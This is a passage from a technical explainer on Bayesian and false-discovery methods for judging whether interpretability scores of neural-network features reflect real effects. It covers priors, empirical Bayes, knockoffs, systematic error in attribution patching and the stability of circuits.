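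That base rate is only a rough guide, because 200 neurons can be enough even if others also contribute. In some studies, the researchers also choose the size of the circuit (the set of components responsible for a behaviour). For their main results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) kept the top 10% of components by attribution score, so those circuit sizes are not evidence about the base rate.

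Their study is more useful for judging whether a finding from one prompt carries over to another. With one attribution method, a median of 89% of the attention heads and processing blocks in a single prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the prompts for the same task. The median for individual neurons was 4%. A researcher who knows that a head matters on some prompts therefore has grounds for a high prior that it matters on the next one, but much weaker grounds if the component is a neuron.

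Knowledge of the task can sometimes supply a numerical prior too. Lindley's example is a test of whether two genes are linked, which happens only if they lie on the same chromosome. With n chromosomes of similar length, the prior probability of no linkage is about (n − 1)/n. The bank's reviewer has less exact knowledge. If recent movers default more often in the bank's records, a model trained on those records is more likely to use the address entry, though it could get much of the same information from length of tenancy.

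Finally, the reviewer could take the prior from another explanation of the same model, which is one of the options in BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME. The danger here is counting the same evidence twice. After a first score s₁ and a second score s₂, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | s₁, s₂) ∝ p(s₂ | θ, s₁) × p(s₁ | θ) × p(θ)

Using the first posterior as the prior for the second score replaces p(s₂ | θ, s₁) with p(s₂ | θ), which is correct only if the errors of the two scores are independent. Suppose a second method also gives the address feature 0.30 with a standard error of 0.12. If the errors are independent, the average of the two scores has a standard error of 0.085, the Bayes factor is 89, and a prior probability of 50% becomes 99%. A reviewer who wrongly assumed independence would also report 99%, even though the correct probability is lower. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the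 Bayes factor is 7.4 and the probability is 88%. If both methods make the same error because they use the same sample of applicants and the same gradients, the second score adds no information and the probability stays at 85%.

Two methods can disagree and still have correlated errors. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods that both multiply an activation difference by a gradient-like signal. The methods' scores for the same prompt had a rank correlation of only 0.36. But one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56, where 1 means identical) than the two methods' circuits for the same task (0.23). Part of the overlap between tasks is real, because removing one task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on that one. Another part may come from the method's bias toward certain components. A prior taken from that method would carry the bias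 into the next analysis, while a prior from actual interventions would avoid this.

### Should "no effect" mean exactly zero?

Critics of the spike argue that an effect is almost never exactly zero, so it makes no sense to give that hypothesis a probability of 15%, or any probability at all. The argument is strong for a dense network, where nearly every component has some path to the output through non-zero weights. In tests on a small language model, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that switching off 11 random neurons reduced the probability of the expected word to about 0.998 of its former value. That change is negligible for most purposes, but a sufficiently precise measurement would detect it.

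In some models, some effects are exactly zero. If the bank's model consists of decision trees and none of them splits on the address entry, switching the entry changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights set to exactly zero. One complete circuit in these models has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In such a model, a component with no path to the output has no effect.

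Jeffreys argued that retaining the hypothesis of no effect means expecting it to predict better than the noisy estimate would, not being certain that it is true. His defence of the spike therefore holds even if no effect is exactly zero. He imagined a geneticist who expects two types of offspring in a ratio of 3 to 1, or 447 and 149, but counts 459 and 137. The geneticist would go on using 3 to 1. Similarly, someone predicting what a network will do after an intervention may do better by treating thousands of tiny effects as zero than by using their noisy scores.

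Lindley conceded that situations calling for an approximate null hypothesis may be the more common ones. Lovric goes further and proposes replacing the null hypothesis that θ is zero with one that θ lies between −δ and δ, where δ is the minimum effect of interest. Someone still has to choose δ, but it has a practical meaning, such as the smallest change in default probability that could alter a lending decision. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) adds that an interval allows a single prior for all effects, with no spike.

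For the bank's reviewer, this answers the objection that the null hypothesis is known to be false, but the width of the prior still matters. Under a single normal prior with t = 0.30, the score raises the probability of an effect larger than δ = 0.1 in either direction from 74% to 92%. With t = 3, the score lowers it from 97% to 95%. The two final probabilities are close only because the wide prior made an effect that large nearly certain before the score.

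A reviewer who thinks that most features have negligible effects would need a prior with a narrow peak and a wider slab. If the peak is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, the Bayes factor is 5.1 when the slab's standard deviation, t, is 0.30 and 0.84 when t = 3, almost the same as with an exact spike. Wagenmakers and Ly prove that, for a fixed p-value and a growing sample, the evidence for the narrow peak approaches the ratio of the two standard deviations (15 to 1 for 0.30 and 0.02), whereas the evidence for an exact spike grows without limit. For most networks, it is therefore better to define "no effect" as an effect below a minimum size, but the reviewer still has to justify the slab.

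### Reporting the sensitivity

A reader with a different prior can redo the calculation if the reviewer reports the Bayes factor along with the posterior. The reviewer should also give the range of slabs over which the conclusion holds. For the address feature, the Bayes factor is above 3, the conventional threshold for substantial evidence, for t between about 0.11 and 0.85.

The calculation can also run in reverse, from the desired posterior to the prior that would produce it. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, credit the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1950. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

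prior odds = posterior odds / BF

A posterior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by the Bayes factor of 5.5 gives prior odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a prior probability of about 78%. Anyone who claims to be 95% sure that the address entry has an effect, based on this score and this slab, must have thought it about 78% probable before seeing the score. Readers can then judge whether anything known about the model justifies that prior.

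Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people pick whichever prior gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues reply that this need not happen, since the point is to expose the required prior and compare it with outside evidence. They also give limits on the Bayes factor for whole families of slabs. For normal slabs centred on zero, the Bayes factor is at most exp(z²/2)/(|z|√e), where e is here Euler's number. The slab in the example already comes close to this limit, so no choice of width would bring the required prior below 77%. Even the most favourable slab of any kind, concentrated entirely on the observed score, would require a prior of 45%, so a reviewer who starts from a prior of one feature in ten cannot reach a posterior of 95% with any slab.

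A decision may be much less sensitive to the prior than the probability is. The 20% threshold suits a researcher who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and at that threshold every prior above about 4% justifies a direct test of the address feature. Reviewers who start at 5% and at 50% will therefore disagree about the probability, but both should run the intervention. If a false alarm is instead four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 80% and the prior has to be at least 42%, so only the reviewer who starts at 50% should run it.

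## Can the prior be learned from the scores of many features?

A researcher who has scored thousands of features of the same model can estimate much of the prior from those scores. This approach, called empirical Bayes, goes back to work by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Charles Stein in the 1950s. A reviewer who has only one score must get the prior from another source.

In the simplest case, every feature has some effect, the effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown standard deviation t, and every score has the same standard error as the address feature, e = 0.12. Each score is an effect plus an independent sampling error, so the variance of the scores across features is t² + e². If 10,000 scores have a variance of 0.1044, the researcher subtracts the 0.0144 due to sampling error and estimates t as the square root of 0.09, or about 0.30. A single score gives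 very little information about t, but 10,000 independent scores determine it to within about 1%.

### The two-groups model

When most features have no effect, the researcher also needs to estimate how many do. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes a method for studies that measure thousands of genes at once. Each feature belongs to a null group, which has no effect, with probability p₀, and to a non-null group with probability 1 − p₀. The standardised score z = s/e has density f₀ in the null group and f₁ in the non-null group, so its density over all features is

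f(z) = p₀f₀(z) + (1 − p₀)f₁(z)

Bayes' rule then gives the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a feature with a given score has no effect:

fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / f(z)

The spike-and-slab calculation for the address feature is a special case in which f₀ is N(0, 1) and f₁ is N(0, 1 + t²/e²). But a researcher with thousands of scores can calculate this rate without choosing a slab, because they can estimate f(z), the density of all the scores, by counting how many fall near z.

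Efron's main example compares the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. Seventeen genes had a z between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of all genes are null, sampling error should put 2.68 null genes in that range, so the estimated local false discovery rate is 2.68/17, or 16%. A smooth curve fitted to the counts in all the ranges gives 24%. The 93% is an estimate based on the assumption that most scores near zero come from null genes, but replacing it with 100% would only raise the 16% to 17%.

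Large collections of scores can make these estimates precise. Efron simulated 1,500 scores, a tenth of them from real effects, with a true local false discovery rate of 12% at z = 3. Estimates of that rate were typically off by about 1 percentage point. With 250 scores, he puts the error at about 2.5 points. Both figures assume that the researcher knows the null distribution.

### An example with 10,000 features

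Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 features, of which 100 have an effect. The effects follow the slab of the running example (t = 0.30), and each score has a standard error of 0.12. The researcher selects every feature whose score is more than 2.5 standard errors from zero. Because of sampling error, 1.24% of the 9,900 null features pass this cut-off, and 35% of the real ones pass it. The expected numbers are as follows.

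| Distance from zero, in standard errors | Features with no effect | Features with an effect | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3 | 96.2 | 8.8 | 8% |
| 3 to 3.5 | 22.1 | 7.2 | 24% |
| 3.5 to 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 59% |
| More than 4 | 0.6 | 13.7 | 96% |
| All above 2.5 | 123 | 35 | 22% |

About 22% of the selected features have an effect, but a feature exactly at the cut-off (z = 2.5) has only about a 5% probability of one, because its Bayes factor is 5.5 and the prior odds are 1 to 99. The 22% is an average over the whole list, which includes some 14 features that almost certainly have an effect because their scores are so far from zero. Using that average for a feature at the cut-off would overstate its probability about fourfold.

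Efron expresses the same relationship as a formula. The false discovery rate of a list, Fdr(z), is the average of the local rate over all the features beyond the cut-off, so the local rate at the cut-off is normally higher:

Fdr(z) = average of fdr(Z) over features with |Z| ≥ z

The most widely used method of controlling false discoveries (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) limits the average probability that a listed feature is null, meaning that it has no effect. It divides the number of null features expected beyond a cut-off by the number of features found there, and picks the longest list for which this ratio is at most a chosen level q. With q = 10%, the cut-off in the example is about 3.74 standard errors, and the list has about 18 features. About two of them are null, as intended, but the feature closest to the cut-off has a 39% probability of being null.

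*Comment* (2008), a published reply to Efron's paper, argues that the local rate, not the p-value, is a fundamental quantity for testing on this scale. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2008) accepts a suggestion to use the average rate to choose which features to report and the local rate to show how certain each one is. To judge whether a particular feature has an effect, a researcher needs the local rate.

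Efron usually reports cases with a local rate of 20% or less, since a higher rate risks wasting investigators' resources, but he admits that this threshold is subjective. Meeting it requires a Bayes factor of at least 36 if at least 90% of the cases are null, and at least 396 if 99% are null. In the 10,000-feature example, a score would have to lie about 4.02 standard errors from zero to meet the threshold.

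Only about 14 of the 100 real features would meet that standard. Similarly, about 422 genes in the prostate study should have been non-null, but only 51 had a local rate of 20% or less. Efron expected that a repeat of the study would produce a list that barely overlapped with the first. A feature's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect.

### What the scores cannot reveal

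The scores determine the local rate much better than they determine how many features have an effect. Suppose 200 features in the example had an effect instead of 100, and the standard deviation of the effects was 0.235 instead of 0.30. The researcher would still expect about 14 features with real effects to score more than 4 standard errors from zero. The expected number of all features between 2.5 and 3 standard errors would rise from 105 to 112, but chance alone makes that count vary by about 10. The probability of an effect would rise from 79% to 84% for a feature at 4 standard errors and from 5% to 10% for one at 2.5, so the choice of prior matters most for borderline scores.

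The difficulty is worse when some effects are tiny. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, points out that the data can set an upper limit on the share of null features but not a lower one, because they cannot rule out that every feature has a minuscule effect. His method, adaptive shrinkage, assumes that effects near zero are the most common and that larger ones are progressively rarer. It represents this prior as a spike at zero plus many normal distributions, all centred on zero:

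g(θ) = π₀δ₀(θ) + Σₖ πₖN(θ; 0, σₖ²)

Here δ₀ is the spike, and the widths σₖ are a fixed grid from very small to very large. The software estimates only the weights πₖ. A score sⱼ with standard error eⱼ has the density

p(sⱼ) = π₀N(sⱼ; 0, eⱼ²) + Σₖ πₖN(sⱼ; 0, σₖ² + eⱼ²)

The software finds the weights that make the whole set of scores most probable, with a penalty that favours a large π₀. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior for each effect, which provides credible intervals as well as the probability of no effect. In simulations with six different distributions of effects, most of the 95% bounds held between 92% and 96% of the time. The lowest coverage across all observations was 87%, for a distribution with many effects too close to zero to detect.

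Stephens also recommends a different summary of the posterior, the local false sign rate:

lfsr = min[P(θ ≥ 0 | scores), P(θ ≤ 0 | scores)]

The local false sign rate is the probability of getting the direction wrong if the researcher has to call the effect either positive or negative. An effect of exactly zero counts as an error either way. In his example, an effect is negative with probability 95%, zero with 3% and positive with 2%, which gives a local false discovery rate of 3% and a local false sign rate of 5%.

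Stephens argues that the sign rate is less sensitive to errors in π₀. For a score of exactly zero, the local false discovery rate can be anything from 0 to 100% depending on π₀, but the sign rate is always at least 50% if the prior is symmetrical. The sign rate can still change a lot, however. In the 10,000-feature example, a feature at z = 2.5 has a sign rate of 95%. If the 9,900 null features instead have tiny effects with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sign rate falls to 32% and the local false discovery rate falls from 95% to zero. Stephens acknowledges that leaving out the spike when some effects really are zero makes the sign rate too low, and he recommends keeping the spike if the analysis has to be cautious.

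Adaptive shrinkage uses each score's own standard error, which matters in interpretability because some features are active on far fewer inputs than others and so have noisier scores. Stephens simulated a mixture in which half the measurements had a standard error of 1 and the rest 10. Methods that used only p-values or z-scores gave less confident results for the precise measurements when the imprecise ones were added, while adaptive shrinkage's results for the precise measurements did not change.

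That advantage depends on effect sizes being unrelated to the standard errors. Stephens warns that genes with more biological variation may have both larger effects and noisier measurements. The same could be true of network features with large activations. His more general model gives θⱼ/eⱼ^α the common prior g, where a positive α means features with noisier scores tend to have larger effects. With α = 1 and a mixture of normal distributions as the prior, the model ranks features in the same order as their p-values do.

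### When the learned prior is wrong

These methods require knowing how the scores of null features are distributed. Suppose the software reports a standard error of 0.12 when the true value is 0.144, perhaps because it treats prompts that share a template as independent. In the 10,000-feature example, about 8.5 null features would then lie more than 4 reported standard errors from zero, instead of 0.6. More than a third of the features beyond that point would have no effect, although the researcher would calculate a share of about 4%.

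Efron shows that the choice of null distribution can decide the result of a study. He proposes an "empirical null", a normal distribution fitted to the central peak of the observed scores. In a comparison of breast cancer patients with two different mutations, the Benjamini–Hochberg method found 107 genes with the standard null and none with the empirical null. In an HIV study, where the central peak was narrower than expected, the empirical null raised the number from 22 to 180. With the standard null, the estimated share of null genes in the HIV data was 120%, which is impossible and shows that the standard null was wrong. However, estimating the null from the data makes the error in the local false discovery rate two or three times as large near the usual threshold.

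An empirical null is also risky in a dense network, where most components may have small but real effects. If these effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the standard error is 0.12, the central peak is 1.3 standard errors wide. It would be equally wide if no component had an effect and the software understated the standard errors by about a quarter. A researcher cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone, and in both the empirical null treats the whole peak as "no effect". A researcher could tell them apart by scoring every feature on two separate random samples of inputs, because only real effects should recur when the sampling errors are independent. The null distribution could also be estimated from the scores of a null network, one known to lack the mechanism.

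The features also have to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores the researcher has no reason to think one more likely to have an effect than another. Suppose the 10,000 candidates are 9,000 neurons, of which 18 have an effect, and 1,000 attention heads, of which 82 do. The overall base rate is still 1%, so the pooled analysis gives any component at z = 2.5 a 5% probability of an effect, when the correct probability is 1% for a neuron and 33% for a head. Fitting a separate prior to each type would fix this if there are enough scores of each. For small groups, partial pooling is a compromise, which some models of concept effects use.

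Sometimes the researcher has prior information about a single feature. Efron adjusts the local rate with the formula

fdrᵢ(z) = rᵢ fdr(z) / [1 − (1 − rᵢ) fdr(z)]

where rᵢ is the odds that feature i is null divided by the same odds for an average feature. He gives the example of a gene with a 50% prior probability of being null in a study where the average is 90%. A local rate of 40% then becomes 6.9%. If the address feature were one of the 10,000, but the reviewer had independent grounds for giving it even odds, the formula would reduce its probability of no effect from 95% to the 15% calculated earlier.

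Correlated errors cause a different problem. Researchers often compute every score from the same sample of inputs, so an unusual sample can push many scores in the same direction. Suppose half of the sampling variance in the 10,000-feature example comes from an error shared by all the scores. If that error is zero, only about 4 null features pass the 2.5 cut-off. If it equals one standard error, about 168 do. The average over many repetitions is still 123, but a researcher normally has only one set of scores.

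Efron finds the same pattern in less extreme cases. With correlations like those in the breast cancer data, the null scores can spread 10% more widely than expected, which more than doubles the number below −3. In 1,000 studies he simulated with correlations of this size, the share of false discoveries averaged 9.1%, close to the target of 10%, but in individual studies it depended strongly on the width of the central peak. An empirical null can adjust for that width but can't recover the information lost when thousands of scores share a few sources of error.

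Learning the prior from the scores does not remove systematic error. The variance left after subtracting sampling error includes any difference between the scores and the true effects that more sampling would not remove, so the learned prior describes the values that the method converges to rather than the true effects. For example, if attribution patching overstates most effects twofold, the learned slab will be about twice as wide as it should be.

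### Knockoffs

A researcher can also limit false discoveries without a prior by comparing each feature with a synthetic decoy, called a knockoff. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the general form of this method, model-X knockoffs. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do. More exactly, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged. The researcher generates the knockoffs without using the response, Y, that the features are supposed to predict.

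The researcher then fits a single model to the originals and decoys together, measures the importance Zⱼ of each feature and the importance Z̃ⱼ of its decoy, and calculates

Wⱼ = |Zⱼ| − |Z̃ⱼ|

A null feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −c is therefore an estimate of how many null features have W at or above c. The researcher selects every feature with W ≥ c, using the smallest c for which

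[1 + number with W ≤ −c] / [number with W ≥ c] ≤ q

If 100 features have W ≥ c and 9 have W ≤ −c, the ratio is (1 + 9)/100 = 0.10. This rule keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q, but it does not estimate the probability that a particular feature is real. With q = 10%, it selects either no features or at least ten, because the numerator is at least 1.

*Knockoffs for the Mass* (Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines a null feature as one that is independent of the response given all the other features. The guarantee holds for any relationship between the features and the response, but it requires an accurate model of how the features are distributed. Small errors in that model do little harm, but the paper shows that cruder approximations can break the guarantee even in simple settings. Exact copies of the features are valid decoys, but they make every W zero,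 so the method selects nothing.

Even good decoys are harder to use with neural networks. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) fed originals and decoys into an ordinary network and found that it often missed nearly all the real features. In one simulation with a nonlinear response, 1,000 observations and a target of 20% for the average share of false discoveries, it found none of the ten real features when there were 200 or 400 candidates. They then added a layer in which each feature competes directly with its own decoy. The network then found essentially all ten, and the average share of false discoveries was at most 13% for every number of candidates tested.

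Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure importance by how strong a penalty on the network's weights has to be before a feature's weights fall to zero. One version trains the network ten times and keeps the features selected in at least half the runs. With a target of 10% and normally distributed features, false discoveries in the supplementary simulations with 25 or 50 candidates averaged at most 9%. With skewed features from a gamma distribution, the figure reached 29%. Liao and colleagues accordingly do not claim an exact guarantee for such data. (Their supplementary tables also list settings with 200 relevant variables out of 150, which is impossible, so those results are best ignored.)

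In all this work, researchers train a network to learn which variables are related to a response. The bank's reviewer has a different problem, because the model already exists. Knockoffs could still help if the reviewer used the model's output as the response and all of its inputs as the features. The output would then be independent of the address entry, given the other entries, if the model ignored the address entry. The same would be true if the other entries determined the address entry exactly, even if the model used it.

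### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. A sparse autoencoder represented the layer 3 activations as 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The response was the positive or negative label that people had given each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar measured importance with a logistic regression on the 512 features and their decoys. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 features (25%).

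Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because an informative feature can miss the threshold for lack of data. In the study, W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, which leaves 180 that were not. If null features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, there are at most about 360 of them, so at least 150 or so features, more than a quarter, should be informative.

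The paper also reports that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of W among the others. Some of this gap arises because the features were selected by W. Picking the top quarter of random, normally distributed values would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, although under the method's assumptions about half of all null features should have negative values.

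The 10% guarantee is uncertain because Enkhbayar generated the decoys as if the features followed a normal distribution, but sparse autoencoder features are usually zero and occasionally large. One of the top three features was active on only 5% of the sentences. In simulations by Liao and colleagues, gamma distributions, which are closer to normal than this, pushed false discoveries well above the target. The results also come from a single random seed, and the classifier's reported 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training data. Even with perfect decoys, the 10% would limit only the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies, so the share among these 129 features could be higher.

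More fundamentally, the 25% cannot serve as the base rate for a prior on effects, because the test measures association with human labels and does not use Pythia's output. A feature can track whether a review is positive even if the later layers never use that information, in which case deleting the feature would not change the output. A feature that does affect the output can also fail the test if other features among the 512 carry the same information about the label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association does not necessarily imply causal importance, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

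To learn that prior, a researcher would have to delete each of the 512 features separately, record the average change in the model's output and its standard error, and fit the two-groups model or adaptive shrinkage to the results. With 100 sentences per feature, this would take about 51,200 runs with a feature deleted, plus 100 unaltered runs for comparison, which is feasible for a model this small. The local false discovery rate would then refer to the effect of deleting the feature. Enkhbayar notes that testing 512 interventions without correcting for their number would produce many false positives, and using the learned base rate corrects for this.

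## What should the noise model include?

The Bayes factor of 5.5 for the address feature assumes that nothing but sampling error separates the score from the effect. A fuller noise model writes the score as

s = θ + b + ε

where θ is the effect, b the systematic error and ε the sampling error. The systematic error combines the approximation error and the mismatch described in the first section. In LIME it includes the misfit between a linear model and a curved one, whereas the variation of a concept vector from one set of random pictures to the next belongs in ε.

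Suppose the bank's software saves time by estimating the effect of switching the address entry from gradients. Its systematic errors are as often positive as negative, with a standard deviation of c = 0.20. If b is normal and independent of both the effect and the sampling error, the variances add, so e² + c² replaces e² in the earlier formula:

BF = √[(e² + c²)/(e² + c² + t²)] × exp{(s²/2) × t²/[(e² + c²)(e² + c² + t²)]}

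The total error variance is 0.0144 + 0.04 = 0.0544, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23. A score of 0.30 is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. The square root term is 0.61 and the exponential term is 1.67. Their product, the Bayes factor, is 1.0, so the score favours neither hypothesis. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of c. Its last column gives the result if the bank sampled without limit and the score stayed at 0.30.

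| Standard deviation of systematic error | Bayes factor, standard error 0.12 | Bayes factor, unlimited sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 6.6 million |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With c = 0.20, unlimited sampling raises the Bayes factor only from 1.0 to 1.2. Even then, the score would have to be about 0.51 to give the original Bayes factor of 5.5.

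Including systematic error in the noise model also weakens conclusions about the effect's direction, which changing the width of the slab hardly affected. Under the normal prior, the posterior mean falls from 0.26 to 0.19, and the probability that the effect is positive falls from 99% to 85%.

The additive form can understate the evidence that an effect exists. If the bank's model ignores the address entry, the gradient for that entry is exactly zero, and so is any score that multiplies the gradient by another quantity. The error is then proportional to the effect. If the method doubles every effect, so that s = 2θ + ε, the Bayes factor is 4.0, not much below 5.5, but the estimated effect (if there is one) drops from 0.26 to 0.14. Other methods can give a non-zero score to an entry that the model ignores. A Shapley value under the conditional rule does so when the ignored entry is correlated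 with one that the model uses. For those methods, the noise model must include b under both hypotheses.

### Estimating the systematic error

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan addressed a similar problem in computer simulations of physical processes. They modeled each real-world observation as the simulator's output times a scaling factor, plus a discrepancy term and measurement error. The discrepancy is the gap between simulator and reality that remains even at the simulator's best settings. They gave the discrepancy its own prior, which assumes it is similar under similar conditions, so they could use observations made under some conditions to correct predictions for others.

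For interpretability scores, the fast approximate method serves as the simulator and exact interventions serve as the observations. The exact interventions are needed because a prior learned from the scores alone treats systematic error as real variation in the effects. For example, if effects have a standard deviation of 0.30 across features and systematic errors have a standard deviation of 0.20, the learned prior will have a standard deviation of 0.36.

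To find c, the bank could pick 20 features at random, switch each one for every applicant, and compare the exact effects with the scores. If the differences have a root mean square of 0.233, subtracting the sampling variance from its square leaves c² = 0.04, so c = 0.20. Twenty features give only a rough estimate, and one standard error either side of it spans about 0.16 to 0.24.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to providing a discrepancy term for attribution patching, and their experiments show why the components checked should be a representative sample. On a single prompt, they measured a representative sample of neurons exactly, took the median error, and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by that amount. They made 256 exact measurements per layer and used those left over from the sample on the neurons with the largest scores. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced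 the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest scores. When they instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest scores, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on one task.

The same problem affected their corrections across prompts. They had measured attention heads mainly on prompts where those heads had large scores. The resulting corrections worked well for factual completion, but when the task was to identify who receives something, they increased the error of the average scores by 52% in one of two models. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with selection bias.

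They also show that a correction should use the average error, with its sign, while the choice of which components to verify should depend on the size of the error that remains after correction. If a component's error is large but changes sign from prompt to prompt, its correction is close to zero, but its estimate on any one prompt is still unreliable. In a Bayesian noise model, the average error shifts the centre of the distribution and the remaining error sets its width.

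Their corrections for average effects are plain means without shrinkage. Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large, which is hard to guarantee from a few measurements. Shrinkage would make overcorrection less likely. If the true average errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 across components, and a component's error varies by 0.40 from prompt to prompt, the mean of four measurements has a standard error of 0.20. The best estimate of the average error is then half the observed mean, and the noise model should include the remaining uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.14.

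### Heavy tails and bounded scores

The Bayes factor of 6.6 million in the table depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, even far from zero. With c = 0.05, if there were no effect, a score of 0.30 would need a systematic error six standard deviations from zero, which is almost impossible under a normal distribution. Real errors can be much less regular, as in the GPT-2 illustration, where four components accounted for most of the error. In the larger experiments by Zhang and colleagues, correcting by the median error beat correcting by the mean in all nine settings, as expected when a few errors are very large.

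A mixture of two normal distributions can represent this. Suppose 90% of systematic errors come from a distribution with standard deviation 0.05, and 10% from one with standard deviation 0.61. The overall standard deviation is still 0.20, but with the standard error back at 0.12, the Bayes factors are quite different.

| Score | Bayes factor, normal errors | Bayes factor, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
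| 0.50 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 3.0 |

Most errors in the mixture are small, so a moderate score is stronger evidence of a real effect than it would be under the normal model. A score of 0.80 is weaker evidence than one of 0.50, because a rare large error becomes a plausible alternative explanation. A reviewer using this model should verify an extreme score directly before relying on it.

Some scores have fixed limits, and a normal noise model can give probability to values outside them. A TCAV score is a share of images, so a binomial distribution for the number of images is more suitable. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, but a normal model centred on 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05 would put 16% of its probability above 1. Statisticians usually avoid this with Fisher's transformation, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which stretches the range near the limits and makes the error roughly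 normal.

### Agreement between methods

Agreement between several methods, which researchers often take as confirmation, is weaker evidence when the methods share errors. Suppose each of three methods flags 80% of the features that have an effect and 20% of those that do not, so a flag from one method has a Bayes factor of 4. If the methods' errors are independent, three flags have a combined Bayes factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises a prior probability of 5% to 77%. If the methods share all their errors, the second and third flags add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 17%.

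A small chance of shared error is enough to remove much of the benefit of combining methods. Suppose the three methods have a 10% chance of repeating one another on a given feature, and their errors are otherwise independent. The probability that all three flag a feature with an effect is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.541. For a feature without an effect, it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.027. The combined Bayes factor is 20, and the posterior probability is 51%. Most of the false triple alarms come from the 10% of cases in which the methods repeat one another.

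Multiplying Bayes factors in this way suits yes-or-no verdicts. When the methods estimate the size of an effect, it is better to average the scores and calculate a single Bayes factor, because the scores should also agree on the size. Suppose three gradient methods each give the address feature 0.30, with a standard error of 0.12 and a systematic error of standard deviation 0.20. The Bayes factor for the average is 3.2 if all the errors are independent, but 1.1 if the methods share the systematic error and only the sampling errors are independent.

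### How much circuit scores vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much scores for connections between components ("edges") vary in the language models GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were working out which of two people receives something, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. Exact patching of every edge took so much computation that they did it only for GPT-2 small, on the recipient and year tasks.

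For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was about half the mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.5). When edge attribution patching was used to approximate the effects with gradients, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

Méloux and colleagues then built 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They ran the whole procedure, from scoring edges to selecting a circuit, on each one. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They also tried new datasets of the same general kind and paraphrased prompts. The table gives their averages over models and tasks.

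| Source of the new prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not fully comparable, because the verb task had no paraphrases. New datasets also gave more stable circuits than bootstrap datasets, which is odd because two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the specific edges, but differences between the datasets could also contribute.

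Changing the method had a much larger effect in some cases. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the procedure gave circuits of 6 and 9 edges for the recipient task. The circuits shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. With circuits this small, moving two or three edges across the selection threshold changes the overlap a lot.

### Variation between inputs is not error in the mean

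A coefficient of variation above 1 sounds as if the score is mostly noise. That is true for a single prompt, but researchers usually select edges by their average score over many prompts. Let μ be the mean effect over all the inputs of interest and τ the standard deviation of the effect across them. Let β be the systematic error that recurs on every input and ω the standard deviation of the error that changes from one input to the next. If those changing errors are independent of the effects, the average score over n inputs follows

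s̄ | μ, β ~ N(μ + β, (τ² + ω²)/n)

The variation between inputs, τ, is a real property of the network. The noise model should include its variance divided by n when estimating the mean effect, and its full variance when predicting the effect on one new input. Suppose an edge's effect is measured exactly on 100 prompts, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the mean is 0.05, so the mean effect over all such prompts probably lies between 0.9 and 1.1, but the effect on the next prompt could easily be anywhere between 0 and 2.

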